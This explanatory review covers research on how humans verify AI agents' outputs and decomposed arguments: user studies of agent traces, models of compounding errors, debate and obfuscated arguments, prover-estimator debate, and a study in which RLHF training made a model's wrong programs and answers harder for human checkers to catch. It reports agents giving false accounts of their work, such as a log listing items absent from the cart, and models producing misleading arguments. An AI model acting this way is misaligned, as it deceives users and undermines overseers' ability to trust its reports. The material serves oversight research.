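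In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and could step in at any time. One task was to find out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. Only three people noticed, and none of them got the right answer. On another task, a participant ordered extra food and the log listed three items in the shopping cart. The participant believed this, but the cart contained only two.

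The second study compared three ways of summarizing the trace of a finished run. The first was a flowchart of the agent's actions, and the second was a short written explanation with links to screenshots, similar to citations. The third was a specification, which listed what a correct answer would require, whether the agent had met each requirement, and what it had assumed. The researchers made all the summaries by hand, and participants could always open the full trace.

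| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Each summary came with different tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, which may explain some of the difference. The specification also took longest. But participants' explanations suggest why the flowchart did badly. When they accepted a wrong answer, they often said the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical, so I would believe it". A flowchart shows the agent's steps clearly but hides how well it carried them out. People can make this mistake with mathematics too, but there the labelers had to check the content of each line.

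### A display that raised confidence without finding more errors

In the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the specification with the full trace. People could click on a requirement or an assumption to go to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary trace, and half the answers in each set were wrong. The agent ran on GPT-5.

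| | Ordinary trace | Trace with specification |
|---|---|---|
| Answers judged correctly | 35 of 48 | 37 of 48 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.1 | 4.7 |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

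People found errors faster with the new display but did not find more of them. They accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers whether they used the new display or the ordinary trace. They judged two more answers correctly overall with the new display because they accepted two more of the right answers. These counts are calculated from the percentages and averages the paper reports.

The change in confidence may be a bigger problem. With the ordinary trace, people were noticeably less sure when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a manager could have asked for a second opinion on the answers they were less sure about. With the new display, they were about equally sure of both. The study was small, and the 95% interval for the rise in confidence about wrong answers runs from almost zero to very large.

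The display may have encouraged this. The researchers based its green ticks on the agent's reasoning, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly counted as met still got a tick. A real system that generated its own checklist could easily do the same. Participants also tended to check whatever was easy to confirm, such as arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere.

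The list of assumptions was the most promising feature. In the first study, only two of the 12 participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affected the price. Participants in the later studies liked having such assumptions written down, and two people in the second study used them to find errors. The list gives a checker something specific to question, but the agent still chooses what to include. One participant in the third study said they could check particular facts but not whether the agent's search was complete.

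The researchers also let participants use a web browser, and many redid the task themselves. Several said they would not make this much effort in everyday life, so detection rates outside the study may well be lower.

### Errors that are hard to find in any display

*From Review to Reuse* (2026) compared a chat log with a diagram of an agent's workflow. On one task, two of the six people with the diagram identified the error, and nobody with the chat log did. The diagram helped less on a task where the agent had treated a fictional location in a CV as a real place in Europe. To catch this, people had to question a particular fact in the CV, and seeing the agent's steps more clearly gave them little reason to do so.

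Yes-or-no judgments can also overstate how well people check reasoning, because someone may reject a wrong answer for a bad reason. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) dealt with this by requiring participants who rejected a solution to identify the step where it went wrong.

Even trained people who know that a run has failed find it difficult to identify which steps were wrong. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators who had practised on other runs marked errors in 50 failed agent runs, with 1,373 steps in total, and had to give specific reasons. Their agreement (Fleiss' kappa) was 0.54, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers kept only the 381 errors on which all three annotators agreed.

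Few users would read a whole run this carefully. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight of agents as spot-checking and rules of thumb. The failed runs from *TRAJDEBUG* averaged about 27 steps, roughly 8 of which contained an error. If a developer checked five random steps of such a run, those steps would include at least one error about 86% of the time. They would include the critical error, the one that caused the run to fail, only about 19% of the time, and the developer would still have to recognize it.

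## How errors pass local checks and add up

People who judge most steps correctly can still misjudge most trees, because the verdict on a tree depends on every step. Suppose a tree has $n$ steps, and people check each one separately under the weakest-link rule, so that one rejected step sinks the tree. Let $a$ be the chance that they accept a sound step and $c$ the chance that they catch a bad one. If the checks are independent, a tree with no bad steps passes with probability

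$$a^n,$$

and a tree with exactly one bad step passes with probability

$$(1-c)\,a^{n-1}.$$

### What the formulas give for Ought's judges

At the best setting for depth-2 claim trees, which other people had written, Ought's judges accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones. The trees had 4.2 steps on average, which gives

$$a = \left(\tfrac{10}{24}\right)^{1/4.2} \approx 0.81, \qquad 1-c = \frac{1/25}{a^{3.2}} \approx 0.08.$$

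The judges would have accepted about 80% of the sound steps and caught about 92% of the bad ones, yet most of the true claims failed.

These values are only an illustration. They assume independence, exactly one bad step in every false tree, and the same number of steps in all trees. If each false tree had two bad steps, $c$ would be about 0.75. One accepted claim in 25 is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 20%, which would bring $c$ down to 0.6. The values also depend heavily on the settings, which Ought chose after seeing the data:

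| Percentile and threshold | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | $a$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 23% | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 25th, 50% | 12 of 24 | 8 of 25 | 0.85 | 0.46 |
| 50th, 75% | 6 of 24 | 4 of 25 | 0.72 | 0.54 |

The counts in the last two rows come from the published precision and recall. At the middle setting, more than half of the bad steps would have gone undetected.

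### More steps, fewer acceptances

Dividing the first formula by the second gives $a/(1-c)$, which doesn't depend on $n$. With the values from Ought's best setting, a sound tree is about ten times as likely to pass as an equally long tree with one bad step. Longer trees pass less often, but passing is equally strong evidence that a tree is sound, at least if the bad tree has only one bad step.

OpenAI's book-summarization trees had about 220 tasks each. If people checked every task in such a tree and accepted 99% of the sound ones, a flawless tree would pass only 11% of the time ($0.99^{220} \approx 0.11$). For it to pass 90% of the time, people could wrongly reject at most one sound task in about 2,100.

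Mistakes in the work compound in the same way. If a model does each of 220 steps correctly 99% of the time, only 11% of its trees contain no mistakes. Suppose the checkers never reject a sound step and catch 90% of the bad ones. A step then passes with probability $0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.991$, so 13.7% of the trees pass, and a fifth of those contain a mistake.

Whether that matters depends on the task. One wrong line ruins a proof, but a book summary can survive a few wrong leaf summaries.

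### A historical case: GPT-3's arithmetic

The research group EleutherAI gave GPT-3 nested sums with one-digit numbers. After ten worked examples, the model either wrote out the steps itself or gave the answer directly. A program scored the answers, and nobody checked the steps as the model worked.

| Depth of nesting | Correct, in steps | Correct, directly | Malformed, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
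| 1 | 66% | 15% | 5% |
| 2 | 39% | 4% | 26% |
| 3 | 17% | 2% | 46% |

Working in steps helped at every depth, but accuracy fell quickly. If each extra level had carried the same risk of error as the first, accuracy would have been 44% at depth 2 and 29% at depth 3. The actual figures were lower because deeper sums also had harder steps. By depth 3, nearly half the responses had unbalanced brackets, the wrong number of steps or some similar fault. EleutherAI reports that the share of incorrect steps rose from 34% to 80%. These figures nearly match the share of wrong final answers, so they may count answers instead of steps.

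Newer models can do such sums easily, so the percentages are out of date. But a value of $a$ or $c$ measured on small trees may still be too optimistic for large trees if the individual steps also get harder.

### Judges who make the same mistakes

The formulas also assume that the results of different checks are independent, which is rarely true. In another EleutherAI test, GPT-3 evaluated functions defined in terms of other functions. It got 22% of the simplest ones right. If successes were independent, it should have solved less than 5% of the problems that needed two such evaluations and about 0.2% of those that needed four. It actually solved 5.7% and 0.9%. The difference may partly be luck, but some problems probably had easy numbers throughout, so GPT-3 was more likely to get all their steps right.

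When errors cluster in this way, a long tree is more likely to come out right. Clustering is less desirable among judges, because the point of having several is usually that one will notice what another missed.

Suppose 10% of bad steps look right to everybody, and each judge has an independent 20% chance of missing each of the others. One judge then misses 28% of bad steps, a majority vote of three misses 19%, and a majority vote of nine misses 12%. Adding judges reduces the independent errors, but the miss rate can't fall below 10% because every judge misses the steps that look right to everybody.

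Some evidence shows how large the common part can be. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a study of how training affects human checking, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had computer science and engineering students judge whether programs written by a model were correct. (This is not the repair study, though some of the researchers are the same.) The students' verdicts had a correlation of 0.49 with the truth but 0.63 with each other. If they had agreed only because each was partly right, the correlation between two students would have been about $0.49^2 = 0.24$. Much of their agreement must therefore have come from something other than correctness, such as which programs looked correct.

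The same numbers show how little more judges would help. If $k$ such judges average their verdicts, the correlation between the average and the truth is

$$0.49\sqrt{\frac{k}{1 + 0.63\,(k-1)}}.$$

This is 0.58 for five judges and stays below 0.62 for any number. Five judges with independent errors would reach 0.78. The calculation is rough because the two published correlations may not cover exactly the same programs, but the gap between 0.24 and 0.63 is large.

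Ought's judges also shared an error, in that they tended to believe even false claims. Recruiting more judges would have made the estimate of this tendency more precise but would not have reduced the tendency itself.

### A missing part has no step of its own

The chance of catching a bad step, $c$, only matters if the bad step is in the tree. The boiler comparison that left out fuel had four prices and a sum, all correct. If a checker accepts each sound step 99% of the time, the comparison passes with probability $0.99^5$, or about 95%, even though it leads to the wrong choice of boiler. A perfect comparison of the same length would pass equally often, and raising $c$ wouldn't change either probability.

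Somebody can catch the omission only by asking whether correct sub-answers would settle the parent task. If they ask this and notice missing parts half the time, the boiler comparison passes 48% of the time. Ought's judges answered this question about the root claims but still often overlooked missing evidence.

Checking the existing pieces more strictly doesn't help either, because it lowers $a$, which reduces the pass rate of complete trees as much as that of incomplete ones.

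### When nobody can find the bad step

Sometimes a decomposition tree contains a bad step that nobody can identify. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on experiments in which two people argued for different answers to physics questions and a third person judged. The debaters split the questions and supplied the sub-answers. A dishonest debater could often build an argument from many plausible steps with a fatal error somewhere among them. Both debaters knew that the conclusion was false, but neither could say which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

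Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a published number of 617 digits. Quick tests show that it is a product of smaller numbers, but they don't reveal which ones, and finding them is far beyond known methods. A dishonest debater who wants to argue that it has no factors picks some number $X$ and makes two claims:

- No factor is smaller than $X$.
- No factor is larger than $X$.

RSA-2048 is the product of two primes, so if a debater divides the possible factors into a thousand ranges and claims that each range contains no factor, at least 998 of the claims are true and at least one is false. An honest opponent knows this, but can't identify a false claim without learning something about where the factors are. Splitting the ranges further makes the problem worse because it adds more true claims, while at most two are false.

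The bad step looks exactly like a sound one, so judges reject it only as often as they reject sound steps. Then $c = 1-a$, both formulas give $a^n$, and the verdict carries no information.

Barnes and Christiano note that a judge might learn to distrust this argument, since it relies on a search that everybody knows to be hard. The physics arguments were more troublesome because they had no similar warning sign. They were long and each step mattered, but this was also true of honest arguments. One honest tree had around 30 nodes when it was less than half complete, and the largest gap between the two sides' probabilities at the leaves was about 100% to 96%. If one debater were certain of 30 independent steps and the other gave each a 96% chance, the other would give the whole argument only a 29% chance. The judge would have to settle a large disagreement about the conclusion by finding a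 tiny one at a single step. Barnes and Christiano report that judges often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which they think is probably unreasonable to expect.

They also give a general recipe for such arguments:

1. Start with the answer to defend, true or false.
2. Find a substantial subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
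3. Argue that the subclaim is true and supports the answer.
4. Repeat.

If the answer is wrong, ten such subclaims are all true only about one time in a thousand (assuming independence), so the argument almost certainly includes a false subclaim that helps support that answer. Each subclaim still sounds like one an honest person would make. A model could produce such an argument without intending to deceive anyone, by splitting a question into parts it can't answer and guessing at them plausibly.

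Random checks can catch errors in some of these arguments. If an argument fails only when at least 10% of its steps are wrong, checking 22 random steps will find a wrong one about 90% of the time. If one wrong step in a thousand is enough to make the argument fail, a 90% chance of finding it requires checking 900 steps. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can trust only arguments that are small enough to search or robust enough to survive several mistakes, and that many important decisions aren't supported by either kind.

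### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules under which an obfuscated argument shouldn't benefit the model that makes it. One model, the prover, answers a question and splits its argument for the answer into smaller claims. A second model, the estimator, only supplies probabilities. At the end, a person judges one claim that has not been split further.

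1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives its own probability that the answer is yes.
2. The prover says whether this probability is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. The prover picks one subclaim, and steps 2 and 3 repeat for it.
5. At the lowest level, the person's judgment replaces the estimator's probabilities.

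Each round rewards the prover for pointing out inconsistencies. Let $p$ be the estimator's earlier probability for a claim. The program draws one combination of subclaims using the estimator's new probabilities, and $z$ is 1 if that combination makes the claim true and 0 if it doesn't. The prover's reward is proportional to

$$s\,(z-p),$$

where $s$ is $+1$ if the prover said "too low", $-1$ for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. For example, if the estimator gave a claim 50% but its later probabilities imply 81%, a prover who said "too low" gains 0.31 on average. Later rounds carry larger rewards, so an estimator can't profit by giving false probabilities early and honest ones at the end.

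Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither model can identify it. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% probability and give the parent claim, which needs all ten to be true, 0%. The prover then has to pick a subclaim to challenge at random. If it says that 90% is too low and the person checks that subclaim, the prover gains 0.1 in nine cases out of ten and loses 0.9 in the tenth, for an average of zero. The estimator only has to report its uncertainty accurately, whereas the honest side in the older form of debate had to find the false subclaim.

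Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two results about these rules. First, an honest prover can guarantee itself a positive average reward, whatever the estimator does, if it can answer all the subclaims and the split is stable. Second, for any prover, some estimator with only moderately more computing power keeps the prover's average reward for wrong answers close to zero. The second result holds even when the split is unstable and the subclaims are too hard for either model.

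Stability means that modest doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each sub-answer has at most an $\epsilon$ chance of being wrong, the parent answer must have at most a $\rho\epsilon$ chance of changing, for some small $\rho$. Suppose 40 of 60 studies find that a drug works. Ten of those 40 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared. If any ten are equally likely to be the wrong ones, each of the 40 has a 25% chance of being wrong. Overturning the conclusion for certain takes at least that much doubt about each study, so $\rho$ is 4. An argument with 40 steps that must all hold has a $\rho$ of 40, since a doubt of only 2.5% about each step could be enough to overturn its conclusion for certain.

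The guarantee for honest provers is weakest for the kind of argument that worried Barnes and Christiano, who wanted a way to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Under the new rules, a prover loses with either kind if the argument is unstable. This protects overseers from accepting flawed arguments but can lead them to reject sound ones, and some questions that both models could answer correctly may have no stable argument.

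The proofs rest on other assumptions as well:

- They treat the person's judgment of a leaf as correct. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human errors, such as the shared ones described above, to future work.
- They concern average rewards, so a particular debate can still end with the wrong verdict.
- They show that a good estimator exists without giving a practical way to build it. The construction in the proof needs to know the true answers, so developers would have to rely on training to find something similar.
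- The bound on the estimator's cost grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim in a split, so the splits have to be narrow.

The first version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by the definition of stability. The corrected version, from July 2026, contains no experiments, so it does not show how often real arguments are stable enough.

### Training against human checkers

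Mistakes are also harder to catch if training favours the ones people miss. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in their main experiment using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a stand-in for them, approve of. One model answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and another wrote programs. Nobody split the tasks into parts for the human checkers, who had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

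| Task and training signal | False positives before | False positives after | All errors before | All errors after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, model of judgments on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, model of general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

People approved more of the model's outputs after it was trained, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. The checkers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they weren't putting in less effort. Nine of the ten programmers made more errors than before.

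After training, the model's wrong programs had fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, so they lacked the structure that helped people repair programs in the other study. People could no longer follow the logic and relied on a few tests of their own. In one case, the untrained model's program passed 58% of the official tests, and its mistake was in a separate, clearly visible function. The trained model's program passed only 27% of the official tests but passed every test that the checker wrote.

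Later work makes these results look less general. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that much of the effect may come from major bugs in the training setup. In the reading task, the reward model never received the passage, and the model in training received so little of it that it could have worked out the answer in only about one case in eight. With little chance of learning to answer correctly, it learned to sound right. When they used a newer model, changed the prompts and supplied the full passage, correctness rose to over 70% instead of stagnating. They reran only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the human study. In the programming task, they found that the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could itself have encouraged dense code.

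The original researchers replied that the flaws in the reward were part of the design, because a person in a hurry can't read a long article either. That describes hurried checking fairly, but their paper had presented the setup as standard practice. The results are therefore weak evidence about ordinary RLHF, though better evidence about training on approval from a judge who can't see the source. Local checks high up in a tree are normally done without seeing the source, as with OpenAI's book summaries.

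Wen and colleagues also warn that developers might not notice such a change by spot-checking outputs, because the outputs could mislead them too. A tool that read the programming model's internal activations was little better than chance at identifying which of its programs were wrong, although a similar tool had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code.

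### Which remedy addresses which failure

Errors get past local checks for different reasons, so a remedy for one can do nothing about another.

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the source | A piece is misleading without its context | Checkers need much more time |
| A second check of rejected steps | Long sound trees rarely pass | More bad steps pass too |
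| Random spot checks | Nobody knows how often steps are wrong | One fatal step in a long tree |
| A second, independent split | A part is missing | Both splits omit the same thing |
| Rebuttals in the critic's own words | A part is missing, or judges share a blind spot | The critic can't find the flaw either |

With access to the source, judges would have corrected the marriage proposal in the summary of *Pride and Prejudice*, but adding more judges with the same passage could not have fixed it. Access to the source works best when checkers can look up one doubtful point at a time, because reading the whole source for every step would cancel the benefit of splitting the task.

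A second check adds little work because only rejected steps need one. Suppose a step fails only if two independent panels reject it. If each panel accepts a sound step with probability $a = 0.99$, a sound tree of 220 steps passes 98% of the time, up from 11% with one panel. But this rule also misses more bad steps. If one panel catches 92% of them, requiring both panels to reject catches only 85%.

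Spot checks are better for judging a system than for showing that a single tree has no errors. If 300 steps chosen at random from many trees are all correct, it's reasonable to conclude that fewer than 1% of the system's steps are wrong. But if one tree of 220 steps contains a single bad step, 22 random checks would find it only 10% of the time. Both figures assume that the checker recognizes a bad step, so it makes sense to give those few checks to an expert with the source and plenty of time.

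Decomposing the task a second time may catch a part that the first decomposition missed. If two people each forget running costs 20% of the time, independently, both forget them only 4% of the time. Asking the same model twice is likely to help less, because whatever led it to omit fuel the first time may do so again. In a rebuttal, a critic can point out the omission directly. Once the critic has written "this leaves out fuel", a judge who would never have thought of fuel can check the claim with a phone call.

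Neither of these helps with an obfuscated argument, where the critic knows that something is wrong but can't identify the error. The overseer can reject such an argument, even though nobody has refuted it, and ask for a different one with several independent lines of evidence. Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest that, for code, the prover should supply enough overlapping tests that the case for the program doesn't depend on any one of them.
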